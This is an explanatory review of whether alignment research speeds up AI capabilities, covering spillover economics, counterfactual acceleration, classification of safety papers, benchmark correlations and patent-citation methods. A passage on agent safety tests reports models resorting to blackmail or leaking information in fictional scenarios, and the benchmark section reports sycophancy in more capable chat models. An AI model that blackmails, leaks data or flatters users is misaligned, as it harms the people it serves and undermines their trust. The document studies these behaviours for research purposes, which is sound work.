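# Measuring whether alignment research speeds up AI capabilities

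## What it would mean for alignment research to speed up capabilities

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One example is training a chatbot to admit that it does not know an answer instead of inventing one. Because the definition depends on purpose, a project still counts as alignment research if its main effect turns out to be a better product. Capabilities are what AI systems can do across general tasks, such as writing working software or solving mathematics problems, and the word also covers research that improves those abilities. Both kinds of research use the same models and often the same staff, so progress in one may help the other. How much alignment research has helped capabilities is a causal question, and economists have spent decades studying a similar one about how one firm's research contributes to another's.

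Much of the argument concerns three lines of alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. For instance, people might compare pairs of summaries of the same article. The second model learns to predict which summary they will prefer, and the first is then trained to write summaries that the second scores highly. Interpretability research studies how the inside of a trained model produces its behaviour; *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes its aim as insight that humans can understand. A researcher might look for internal signals that change when a model states something false. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In a proposed method called debate, two AI systems might argue over whether a long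 program contains a flaw, in front of a human judge who could not have checked the program alone.

### Why a welcome effect may be a cost here

A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one group's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, explain that other firms can copy an invention or learn from the original research without bearing its full cost. In their best-known example, the economist Zvi Griliches estimated in 1958 that the average dollar put into hybrid corn research was returning 700 percent a year by 1955. Seed and corn producers kept almost none of that return, which went to consumers through lower prices and higher output. Griliches recognized that this figure was like the return on an oil well that struck oil, calculated without counting the dry holes. Judging alignment research by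 its most famous technique could overstate its spillovers in the same way.

Broader estimates also put the social return to research and development above the private return. Bloom and colleagues cite one, based on three decades of data on US firms, in which the social return is about 60 percent and the private return about 15 percent. A firm that keeps a quarter of the value its research creates will do too little research, which is the standard argument for subsidies.

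Economists do recognise harmful spillovers. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) list firms taking market share from one another, firms duplicating each other's work, and early inventors "fishing out" the easy ideas. The usual example is a "me-too" drug, which captures a rival drug's market but is barely better for patients. Unlike these harms, the feared harm from alignment research comes from the new knowledge being useful. Other developers could use it to build a more capable system, which may arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. A capabilities externality is the part of a spillover from alignment research that raises capabilities.

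The ordinary case for subsidizing research still applies to alignment research, even if that research speeds up capabilities. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that firms probably supply too little AI safety research, because algorithms spill over more readily than physical assets do and exploratory research has large upfront costs. Firms may neglect alignment research because rivals would share the benefit, even though part of that benefit is capability. A subsidy would then increase both alignment research and capabilities.

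### Four channels

The simplest way for alignment research to help capabilities is for someone to reuse a technique. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field published in 2026 by a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the example of WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT models that could browse the web. In 2021, some of its developers regarded it as alignment work because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. By this account, OpenAI reused much of WebGPT's code in ChatGPT, along with techniques from InstructGPT, an earlier model it had trained with RLHF. How much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success is still disputed.

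The understanding gained from alignment research can speed up capabilities even when nobody reuses its methods. Suppose interpretability researchers find that a model loses track of long documents because one component stops passing information forward. An engineer who hears of this can redesign the component. This effect is hard to document because the engineer may never cite the finding. In the 2026 forum debate *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, one defender of potentially dual-use alignment work accepts that many alignment experiments will teach AI companies more about the effects of training.

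Alignment research can also speed up capabilities by making AI more profitable, even if the model gets no better at mathematics or programming. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" in which companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system but a huge incentive to deploy a somewhat better aligned one, because it is useful though still not trustworthy. Trout makes a compatible point about hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Unreliability probably slows adoption in areas such as core financial services, so a firm that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage. Sales and investment then pay for more computing power and more researchers. *What just happened?* credits the launch of ChatGPT with drawing many billions of dollars into the field.

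Finally, people take what they know with them when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 began work there with Jack Rae on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Until then, DeepMind's leaders had paid fairly little attention to such models. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he told them they had to catch up. This account comes from *What just happened?*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. It is good evidence that knowledge can spread this way, but it cannot show how much later DeepMind would have started on large language models without him.

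These channels leave different evidence. Reuse may show up in citations or code, moves between employers in career records, and investment in company accounts. A study that counts citations will miss most of the investment and most of the moves between employers.

### Counterfactual acceleration

The quantity that matters is counterfactual acceleration: how much earlier a level of capability arrives than it would have without the alignment research. For any chosen level,

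acceleration = (arrival date without the research) − (arrival date with it).

Suppose a model first passed a demanding software test in March, but without the research this would have happened in August. The acceleration at that level would be five months. The acceleration can also be negative, because alignment work may draw talented people away from capabilities research, or a technique may reduce general performance, a loss known as a safety tax.

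The historical record shows only one of the two dates. The other has to be inferred by arguing about what would have happened otherwise, which is most of the difficulty. Another set of NBER slides calls spillovers "slippery to try to measure" and notes that many or most of the important policy questions require constructing a counterfactual, not just describing what happened.

Anyone estimating the effect also has to decide whether "without the research" means without one paper, one technique or the whole field. If two laboratories are about to publish the same technique, removing either one's work changes nothing, while removing both could cause a delay of years, so estimates for single projects do not add up to the effect of the field. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post, warns that if every alignment researcher reasons that others would soon have done the same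 work, their small accelerations can accumulate. The effect also depends on what the researchers would have done instead. If they would all have gone into capabilities research, their alignment work might on balance have slowed capabilities down.

A commenter on that post suggests measuring the effect by estimating how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same amount of progress. This rule follows from a simple model in which capability C grows exponentially, dC/dt = kC. A technique that multiplies capability by 1 + g brings every later level forward by ln(1 + g)/k. If capability doubled every eight months, for example, a 10 percent gain would bring every later level forward by about 1.1 months. Under exponential growth, then, the shift in dates stays the same size, whereas the post had argued that a small early push grows into a much larger shift. Another commenter thought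 that the shift might grow under a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The rule assumes that the gain permanently adds to whatever others would have found. Suppose instead that another laboratory would have discovered the same technique a year later. The world without the alignment research then catches up, and both worlds reach every later capability level on the same date. The acceleration lasts beyond rediscovery only if the head start changed something else in the meantime, such as by attracting investors or training staff who then raised the growth rate k. The money and people that an early technique attracts may therefore matter more in the long run than the technique itself.

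The number of uses and shares of credit are easier to obtain than a technique's acceleration of capabilities, but neither measures it. Every chatbot on the market could rely on a technique that had sped up capabilities very little, if a substitute nearly as good was available. Counterfactual effects, unlike shares of credit, don't have to sum to 100 percent. If a product needs five inventions and none has a substitute, removing any one of them delays the product, even though an equal division of credit gives each a fifth.

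Acceleration also differs from the net effect on risk. Research that brings a dangerous capability forward by a month may make the resulting system much safer. Weighing these effects requires judging how dangerous the system is and what people would have done with the lost month.

### The worry and the reply to it

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an influential early statement of the problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing how AI might cause existential catastrophe. They describe two ways a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure: improve that score alone, or make the model more capable in general. The second approach produces what they call capabilities externalities. Its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more harm.

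Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, the ability of a model to notice unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection, so a researcher could report safety progress after building a more accurate classifier. Some methods, however, improve detection without substantially changing accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider training on human preferences about summaries, answers and code more problematic, since "users prefer smarter models". They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Because accuracy is a capability, they advise safety researchers to work on calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (whether it reports what it internally represents as true).

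They propose that researchers report the change in the safety metric alongside the change in some correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The aim is to improve the balance between the two, which they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio but don't define with a formula. They add that more cautious researchers should try to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

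Such reports would be useful, but the ratio does not directly measure counterfactual acceleration. A method that raises capabilities can still improve the ratio if it raises safety by more. Testing a technique on one model indicates what it could contribute through reuse, but not how soon someone else would have found it or whether the improved product attracted investors.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (June 2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch made the broader claim that safety and alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI. His reason is that companies almost immediately use the ability to make AI systems do what people want, both in products and in the internal tools their developers use to build the next system. Critch bases the claim on some fifteen years of observation and conversation,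 not on measurements, and it would hold whether a technique saved a day or a year. He does not treat shorter timelines as always bad, because earlier progress might prevent a build-up of unused computing power that a later system could suddenly exploit.

Many people in the field think that useful safety work inevitably makes systems more useful. TW123, a forum contributor, describes an ongoing dispute between people who accuse AI companies of doing capabilities work under the name of alignment and people who think good alignment research is impossible without capability gains. The second position is partly right, since a system that does what its user intends is a better tool. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* presents this as an advantage, because companies will adopt safety techniques that also make them more competitive. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards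 Alignment*, likewise argues that pressure to release new models gives companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

Many alignment researchers appear to accept some risk of advancing capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports on a survey of more than a hundred of them, all grant-funded. About 70 percent disagreed that alignment research should not be done if it might advance capabilities. The respondents have a stake in the answer, and their views on what is acceptable don't indicate how much alignment research speeds up capabilities.

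The more recent argument is about how much alignment research speeds up capabilities. The post that opened the debate in *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* holds that current AI systems are poor at alignment research and capabilities research for many of the same reasons, including bad reasoning about messy conceptual questions and unreliability where no one can check the answer. Fixing those faults for alignment would speed up both. The main critic replies that most alignment work has some externalities, but that they are often small because AI companies already push so hard on general abilities that an outsider adds little. Narrow training also tends not to improve other abilities much. Someone could make models much better at Ainu, a language with few living speakers, and even at debating ethics in Ainu, without improving how they debate ethics in English. The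 post's counterexample is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a modest way to get better answers and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Its author would update on cases where researchers improved narrow abilities in language models without using a more general mechanism that would work in other domains.

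## Deciding which research counts as alignment and which as capabilities

To count how often capabilities papers draw on alignment papers, researchers first have to decide which papers belong to each group. Studies of spending or job moves face the same problem. There is no agreed list, and the choice can change the result. A study that counts all work on making models reliable as alignment research will probably find more links to capabilities research than one that counts only work on deceptive or disobedient systems.

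Researchers can classify work by its stated aim, the team or funder behind it, its topic, or its effect on models. The same work on RLHF, robustness or process supervision can count as alignment under one of these rules and capabilities under another. Robustness research is meant to keep a model working when its inputs are unusual or designed to fool it. Process supervision rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, not only for a correct final answer. That could make the reasoning easier to check, but researchers also use it to raise mathematics scores.

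| Rule | RLHF | Robustness | Process supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated aim | Alignment if the paper wants models to follow people's intentions | Alignment if the paper gives safety as its motive | Alignment if the aim is oversight, capabilities if it is better mathematics |
| Team or funder | Alignment from a safety team, capabilities from a product team | Capabilities, unless a safety team or funder is behind it | Depends on the team |
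| Topic | Usually alignment | Safety on broad lists, a separate category on narrow ones | Alignment on at least one published keyword list |
| Measured effect | Mostly capabilities, if the measure is how much people like the answers | Splits by type of test | Capabilities, if the measure is mathematics |

### Stated aim and team

Sorting by stated aim fits a definition of alignment research based on purpose and does not require knowing how the work turned out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, applied a version of this method to mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched two publication databases for AI papers that mentioned words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. They read the resulting 2,783 papers in two rounds and kept 383, dropping any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, along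 with papers that were off topic or too specialized.

Those 383 papers are about 14 percent of what the search found, which is not a measure of safety's share of AI research as a whole. The largest category concerned noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly because some of their training examples are mislabeled. The collection also includes a well-known paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. This version of the stated-aim rule therefore includes both RLHF and a lot of robustness work.

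Stated aims can be misleading, however. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for safety grants, and that companies have a similar reason when the public is worried about AI. The paper calls presenting capabilities gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

They are just as critical of sorting by team, which they call "safety by association". People treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from being an ordinary capabilities paper. Under this rule, RLHF would change category whenever a company moved the project from its safety team to its product team. But the rule works well for a funder who wants to know what its own grants did for capabilities, because the relevant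 research is whatever those grants paid for, however it is labeled.

### Topic, and how much research is about safety

Only the topic rule is practical for tens of thousands of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how seldom safety and ethics researchers work together. They first had to find the safety papers among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, including "human feedback", "process supervision" and "AI robustness", and 102 ethics terms, and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of these papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, or 2.8 percent of the original collection, and 609 matched terms from both lists.

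*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger share. It labelled 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5 percent, as safety and reliability research. The papers all had authors at five leading companies or six US universities. The category includes privacy, bias and policy as well as alignment, and its definition of alignment includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which clearly covers RLHF. The high share therefore reflects both a broad definition and an unusual set of institutions.

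The most recent count, from November 2026, uses a deliberately narrow definition. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences to investigate whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. By that definition, 2,182 papers (3.1 percent) were about safety, and the yearly share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

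Silva and Oduro classified papers by both topic and stated aim. A language model first sorted every title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second model, given longer instructions, then checked whether safety was a main goal of each candidate safety paper or a side note. This reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Robustness papers counted as safety if they concerned language models or AI agents, and as reliability if they concerned narrow image-recognition models.

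"Safety" in these counts covers more than alignment. Silva and Oduro's total includes 422 papers on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Their closest categories to RLHF, interpretability and scalable oversight are alignment training (398 papers), interpretability (761) and scalable oversight (113). Together these make up 1.8 percent of the 69,290 papers.

The papers behind Silva and Oduro's 3.1 percent are largely different from those behind Roytburg and Miller's 2.8 percent, even though the two figures are close. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under safety and checked where the first-stage classifier had placed them. It had put only 27.3 percent in safety, with 31.0 percent in reliability, 32.1 percent in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. Two citation studies of "the safety literature" could therefore include about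 the same number of papers but measure the influence of mostly different research.

Conference counts also leave out much alignment work. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints and company reports, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded the online forums where many alignment researchers publish. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large research database they used, so they had to collect them from the company's website. If AI companies read the missing work most closely, a study based on conference papers will understate the influence of alignment research.

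### Sorting by measured effect

Ren and colleagues wanted a rule that did not depend on what researchers say about their work. They asked whether the field's safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measure something different from general ability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They arranged the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

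Next they reduced each row to a single number. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, then

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the table. Models that did well on one capability benchmark mostly did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat scored −7.56.

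Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 100 percent if two tests put the models in the same order and −100 percent if the orders are reversed. They treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

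| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in scalable oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
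| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely tied to capabilities. The strongly negative result for WMDP is unsurprising, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more interesting because the more capable of these chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

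The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues used two metrics for calibration, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended as a safety topic. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while root mean squared calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation. The two differ because the Brier score adds to its calibration term a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A researcher who sorts projects by their effect could therefore classify the same calibration project as alignment or capabilities, depending on the metric.

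Robustness research splits in a similar way. Among image classifiers, accuracy on naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberately designed changes in the image had a correlation of −41.8 percent. RLHF counts mostly as capabilities research if it is judged by whether people prefer the answers, and so does process supervision. Ren and colleagues object that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean improving mathematics scores and giving feedback on a model's reasoning steps. Ren and colleagues do not regard this as a distinct safety problem.

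"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) concludes that the field should define AI safety as a set of research goals that can be empirically separated from general capabilities. That definition might help a funder choose new projects, but it would ruin a study of capabilities externalities because, by definition, no alignment research could raise capabilities. RLHF, for example, would drop out of the sample once someone showed that it raised capabilities. Such a study should therefore select papers by their stated aim or topic, and then measure their effect on capabilities.

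### Why the correlations do not show an effect of safety research

Safetywashing compares benchmark scores across models that differ in size, training data and much else, so the scores can be correlated even if safety research had no effect on them. Suppose a company trains a small, a medium and a large model without using any safety technique. They score 40, 60 and 80 on a reading test, and the same on a truthfulness test. The correlation is 100 percent because both scores rose with model size. The real data fit this explanation quite well. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8 percent correlation with the estimated computing power used to train each model, about the same as with the capabilities score.

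The correlation can also miss a large effect on capabilities. If a technique added ten points to every model's capabilities score, the models would stay in the same order and the correlation would not change. Detecting the effect requires testing the same model with and without the technique, which is also how researchers measure a safety tax.

Later studies support the broad pattern but give reasons to distrust individual correlations. The closest to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them after removing those with formatting problems or little spread. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capabilities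 were strongly negative. The findings held when the study separated models released before October 2024 from later ones.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. Some of the link between a safety benchmark and capabilities may therefore come from the format of the questions.

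How closely a safety test tracks capabilities can also depend on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. A measure that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that models correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, compared with 0.85 in the first nine models tested.

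Wang and colleagues also used fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail or leak information. More capable models behaved worse in a group of 21 (a correlation of −0.44), but the relationship was much weaker in an expanded group of 40 (−0.16). Among models from the same developer, the correlations averaged close to zero. Models of similar ability differed in safety depending on who had made them, so how developers train their models may well affect safety. But the study included only a few models from each developer, and Wang and colleagues say that none of these results is causal.

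*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety, which it measured by models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It measured general capability by ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues used ratings from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark, so researchers have used how much people like a model's answers as a measure of both capability and alignment.

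### What classification errors do to a citation count

Even with a perfect definition, a classifier will make mistakes, and they matter more when the category is rare. To use invented numbers, suppose a collection contains 100,000 papers, 2,000 of them about alignment, and a classifier finds 90 percent of the alignment papers but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would flag 1,800 alignment papers and 1,960 others, so more than half of the flagged papers would not be about alignment.

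| | Papers | Flagged as alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 1,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,760 |

Of the 3,760 papers the classifier flagged as alignment research, 1,800 (48 percent) are about alignment. The classifier looks accurate on each type of paper, but there are so many non-alignment papers that a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true positives.

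Now suppose that capabilities papers cite each alignment paper 10 times on average and each ordinary paper 4 times. The flagged group contains 1,800 papers with 10 citations and 1,960 with 4, so its average is

(1,800 × 10 + 1,960 × 4) / 3,760 ≈ 6.9.

Wrongly flagging ordinary papers as alignment research makes alignment research look less distinctive than it is. Suppose alignment papers average 10 citations and ordinary papers average 4, a true gap of 6. If just under half of the flagged papers really belong, and the false positives attract citations like ordinary papers, the study would report a gap of about 2.9. In general, the measured gap is about p times the true one, where p is the share of flagged papers that really belong. The same error can make alignment research look more influential than it is. If capabilities researchers largely ignored alignment work, so that alignment papers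 averaged only 2 citations, the measured average would be about 3.0.

Roytburg and Miller tested their list of safety keywords on 75 known safety papers and 75 unrelated ones. It flagged 90.67 percent of the safety papers but also 41.3 percent of the unrelated ones, so they added a language model. The 41.3 percent figure is probably too high for the whole collection, since the unrelated papers came from the NeurIPS conference, where only about 13 percent of all papers matched any term on either of their keyword lists. The language model did much better, agreeing with one human annotator in 109 of 120 cases and with another in 113.

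Silva and Oduro compared the first-stage classifier with a second language model, and the two agreed on whether to keep or drop 98 percent of papers. Disagreement on 2 percent of all 69,290 papers would be almost 1,400 papers, about a sixth of the number that the first stage kept as ethics and safety papers (8,374). The models agreed 85 percent of the time on the harder question of whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper. One of the study's authors reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about this, and sided with the original classifier on 29.

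A citation study can partly correct for false positives by checking a random sample of flagged papers by hand. In the invented example, checking 200 papers would estimate the 48 percent to within about seven percentage points, and dividing the measured gap of 2.9 by 0.48 recovers the true gap of 6. This correction works only if the false positives are cited at the ordinary rate. In practice, many of them will be papers on robustness or model evaluation, which capabilities researchers may cite far more often than the average paper, so the hand check should record their citations too.

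## Patent citations as a record of knowledge flows

Once researchers have decided which papers are about alignment, they need a way to tell whether capabilities researchers draw on them. Economists have faced a similar problem with inventions, and their best-known solution uses patents.

A patent is a property right in the commercial use of an invention. The published document cites earlier patents, and the legal purpose of these citations is to identify what people already knew, which the new patent cannot claim. US applicants must disclose any relevant earlier inventions they know of. The patent examiner, who decides on the application, then searches for others and sets the final list of citations. If patent Y cites patent X, then in principle Y builds on knowledge in X.

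Patent citations are valuable because knowledge flows are otherwise hard to observe. The economist Paul Krugman had argued that economists should focus on other reasons why industries cluster in particular places, partly because knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992) replied in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* that patent citations provide part of that trail. They used citations to test whether knowledge spills over mainly to nearby inventors, and many later studies have used or criticized their method.

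### The matched test

Patents can receive many citations from nearby even if distance makes no difference to learning, because research on a technology can be concentrated in one place. For example, many Stanford patents concern semiconductors, and a large share of semiconductor researchers work in Silicon Valley, so many citations would come from there anyway. To test whether inventors learn more easily from their neighbours, Jaffe and colleagues therefore had to estimate how much clustering to expect without such an effect. They used matched controls, which are comparison patents of the same technology and date. Their test had five steps.

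1. They chose the "originating" patents whose influence they wanted to trace. These included all 482 successful applications by US universities from 1980, along with corporate patents of the same technology class and application year. They assembled a similar set for 1975.
2. They found every patent that cited one of these by the end of 1989, about 10,000 in all.
3. They set aside self-citations, in which the same organization owned both patents, because a firm that builds on its own work has not received a spillover. Self-citations made up 9 percent of citations to the 1980 university patents and 25 percent of citations to 1980 patents from the firms with the largest research budgets.
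4. For each citing patent, they picked a control from the same technology class (there were about 400) and the same application year, granted as close as possible to the same date.
5. They compared the share of citing patents that came from the same place as the originating patent with the share of controls that did.

For the 1980 university patents, the results were:

| Same place as the originating patent | Citing patents | Controls | t-statistic |
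| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 69.3% | 58.5% | 7.24 |
| State | 10.5% | 4.1% | 7.90 |
| Metropolitan area | 6.9% | 1.1% | 9.57 |

The t-statistic is the difference between the two shares divided by its standard error, which indicates how far the difference would typically vary by chance. If p₁ is the share for citing patents, p₀ the share for controls and n the number of citations, then

t = (p₁ − p₀) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n}.

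With 2,046 citations, the gap between 6.9 and 1.1 percent is more than nine standard errors, and a gap of more than about two is unlikely to arise by chance. Including self-citations would have raised the 6.9 percent to 12.6 percent and made the spillover look much larger than it was.

The results for 1975 were weaker. Patents from the biggest research spenders had no excess of citations from the same country or state, but did have one from the same metropolitan area. Jaffe and colleagues considered the whole test conservative. If firms had moved to Silicon Valley to learn from one another, the controls would be concentrated there partly because of spillovers, and subtracting them would remove some of the effect the test was meant to detect.

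### How close a match has to be

In 2005, the economists Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued that the controls were not similar enough. A patent class can include quite different technologies, which alone can produce a false spillover. Suppose a class contains two technologies in equal amounts. Half the patents on the first come from Boston, and a tenth of those on the second. A Boston patent on the first technology is cited by other patents on that technology, so 50 percent of its citations come from Boston. The controls are drawn from the whole class, so only 30 percent of them come from Boston. The test would show a gap of 20 percentage points even if location had no effect on who learned from whom.

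Thompson and Fox-Kean therefore matched by subclass, a far more detailed category. In their strictest version, the control patent also had to share a subclass with the originating patent. The excess of citations from the same state and metropolitan area disappeared, but the excess from the same country remained.

In a reply the same year, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg said there was no systematic evidence that subclasses gave closer matches (as reported in *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013). They also objected to the sample size, because Thompson and Fox-Kean had started from patents granted in a single month, January 1976, and had only 2,122 controls for their main result.

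Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, repeated the strict test on a much larger scale, with between 38,000 and 80,000 originating patents from each of four years. The shares from the same metropolitan area as the originating patent were:

| Year of originating patents | Citing patents | Controls from the same broad class | Controls under the strictest match |
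| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 8.1% | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 1986 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| 1996 | 11.9% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 2006 | 14.1% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

For the 1976 group, strict matching reduces the gap from 4.6 percentage points to 0.7, which is too small to distinguish from chance, so Thompson and Fox-Kean's result holds for the period they studied. In the three later groups, a little over half of the gap remains and is statistically significant. Coarse matching seems to exaggerate spillovers substantially, but not to account for all of them. The strict figures are less certain than they look because Kwon and colleagues could find a strict control for only about a third of the citing patents in the 1976 group and 43 percent in the 2006 group.

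Another re-test suggests that averages can hide opposite effects. Murata and colleagues measured the distances between inventors and tested each technology class separately. Citations were unusually local in more than 70 percent of classes with broad controls. With subclass controls, they were unusually local in about a third of classes and unusually spread out in more than a tenth. A study of alignment research could have the same problem if capabilities researchers used RLHF papers more than their matched controls but interpretability papers less than theirs, so it should test the two groups separately before combining them.

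### Whether inventors learned from the patents they cite

All of these tests assume that a citation gives some indication of what the inventor knew. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty checked this assumption in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* by asking inventors. The idea came from a research manager who would not let them interview the company's scientists but pointed out that they were free to write to the addresses on the patents.

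The survey received 166 replies from inventors with patents granted in 1993. Each inventor answered questions about three earlier patents. The inventor's own patent cited two of them. The third was a placebo that the inventor's patent did not cite, matched to one of the cited patents by class and year. The questionnaire did not reveal which one was the placebo.

In about 38 percent of the answers about real citations, the inventor reported learning of the earlier invention before or while developing the new one. In about a third, the inventor learned of it after the work was essentially finished, often during the patent application. In slightly less than a third, the inventor had never heard of it before the survey. Taking all the questions together, Jaffe and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the answers showed a fairly clear spillover, a quarter a possible one and half none. Inventors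 were much less familiar with the placebos, and over 80 percent gave them the lowest possible rating. Citations therefore contain information about knowledge flows, but treating each one as a case of learning would give roughly twice the true number, or four times if only the clear cases count.

The survey paper concluded that total citations between large groups, such as countries or types of organization, can still serve as a proxy for how much knowledge flows between them. This is reasonable if empty citations are about equally common in every group. The proxy would fail for AI papers if, for example, capabilities researchers often cited alignment work out of courtesy but cited other papers only when they used them.

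When an inventor doesn't know about a patent that theirs cites, a lawyer or an examiner usually added the citation. *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2017) cites an estimate by Alcácer and Gittelman that examiners add 63 percent of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 percent of patents. At the European Patent Office, examiners add most citations. Many databases now record who added each citation, so researchers can drop those from examiners. But this can discard real knowledge flows, because an inventor may have deliberately left out a useful patent that the examiner then added.

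Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, used examiners' citations as controls for inventors' citations. Both kinds appear on the same patent, so the method does not require finding a second patent on a similar technology or relying on the disputed technology classes. At the average time lag, US inventors' citations were 25 percent more likely than examiners' citations to come from the same state or metropolitan area as the citing patent. This supports the idea that inventors know more about local work.

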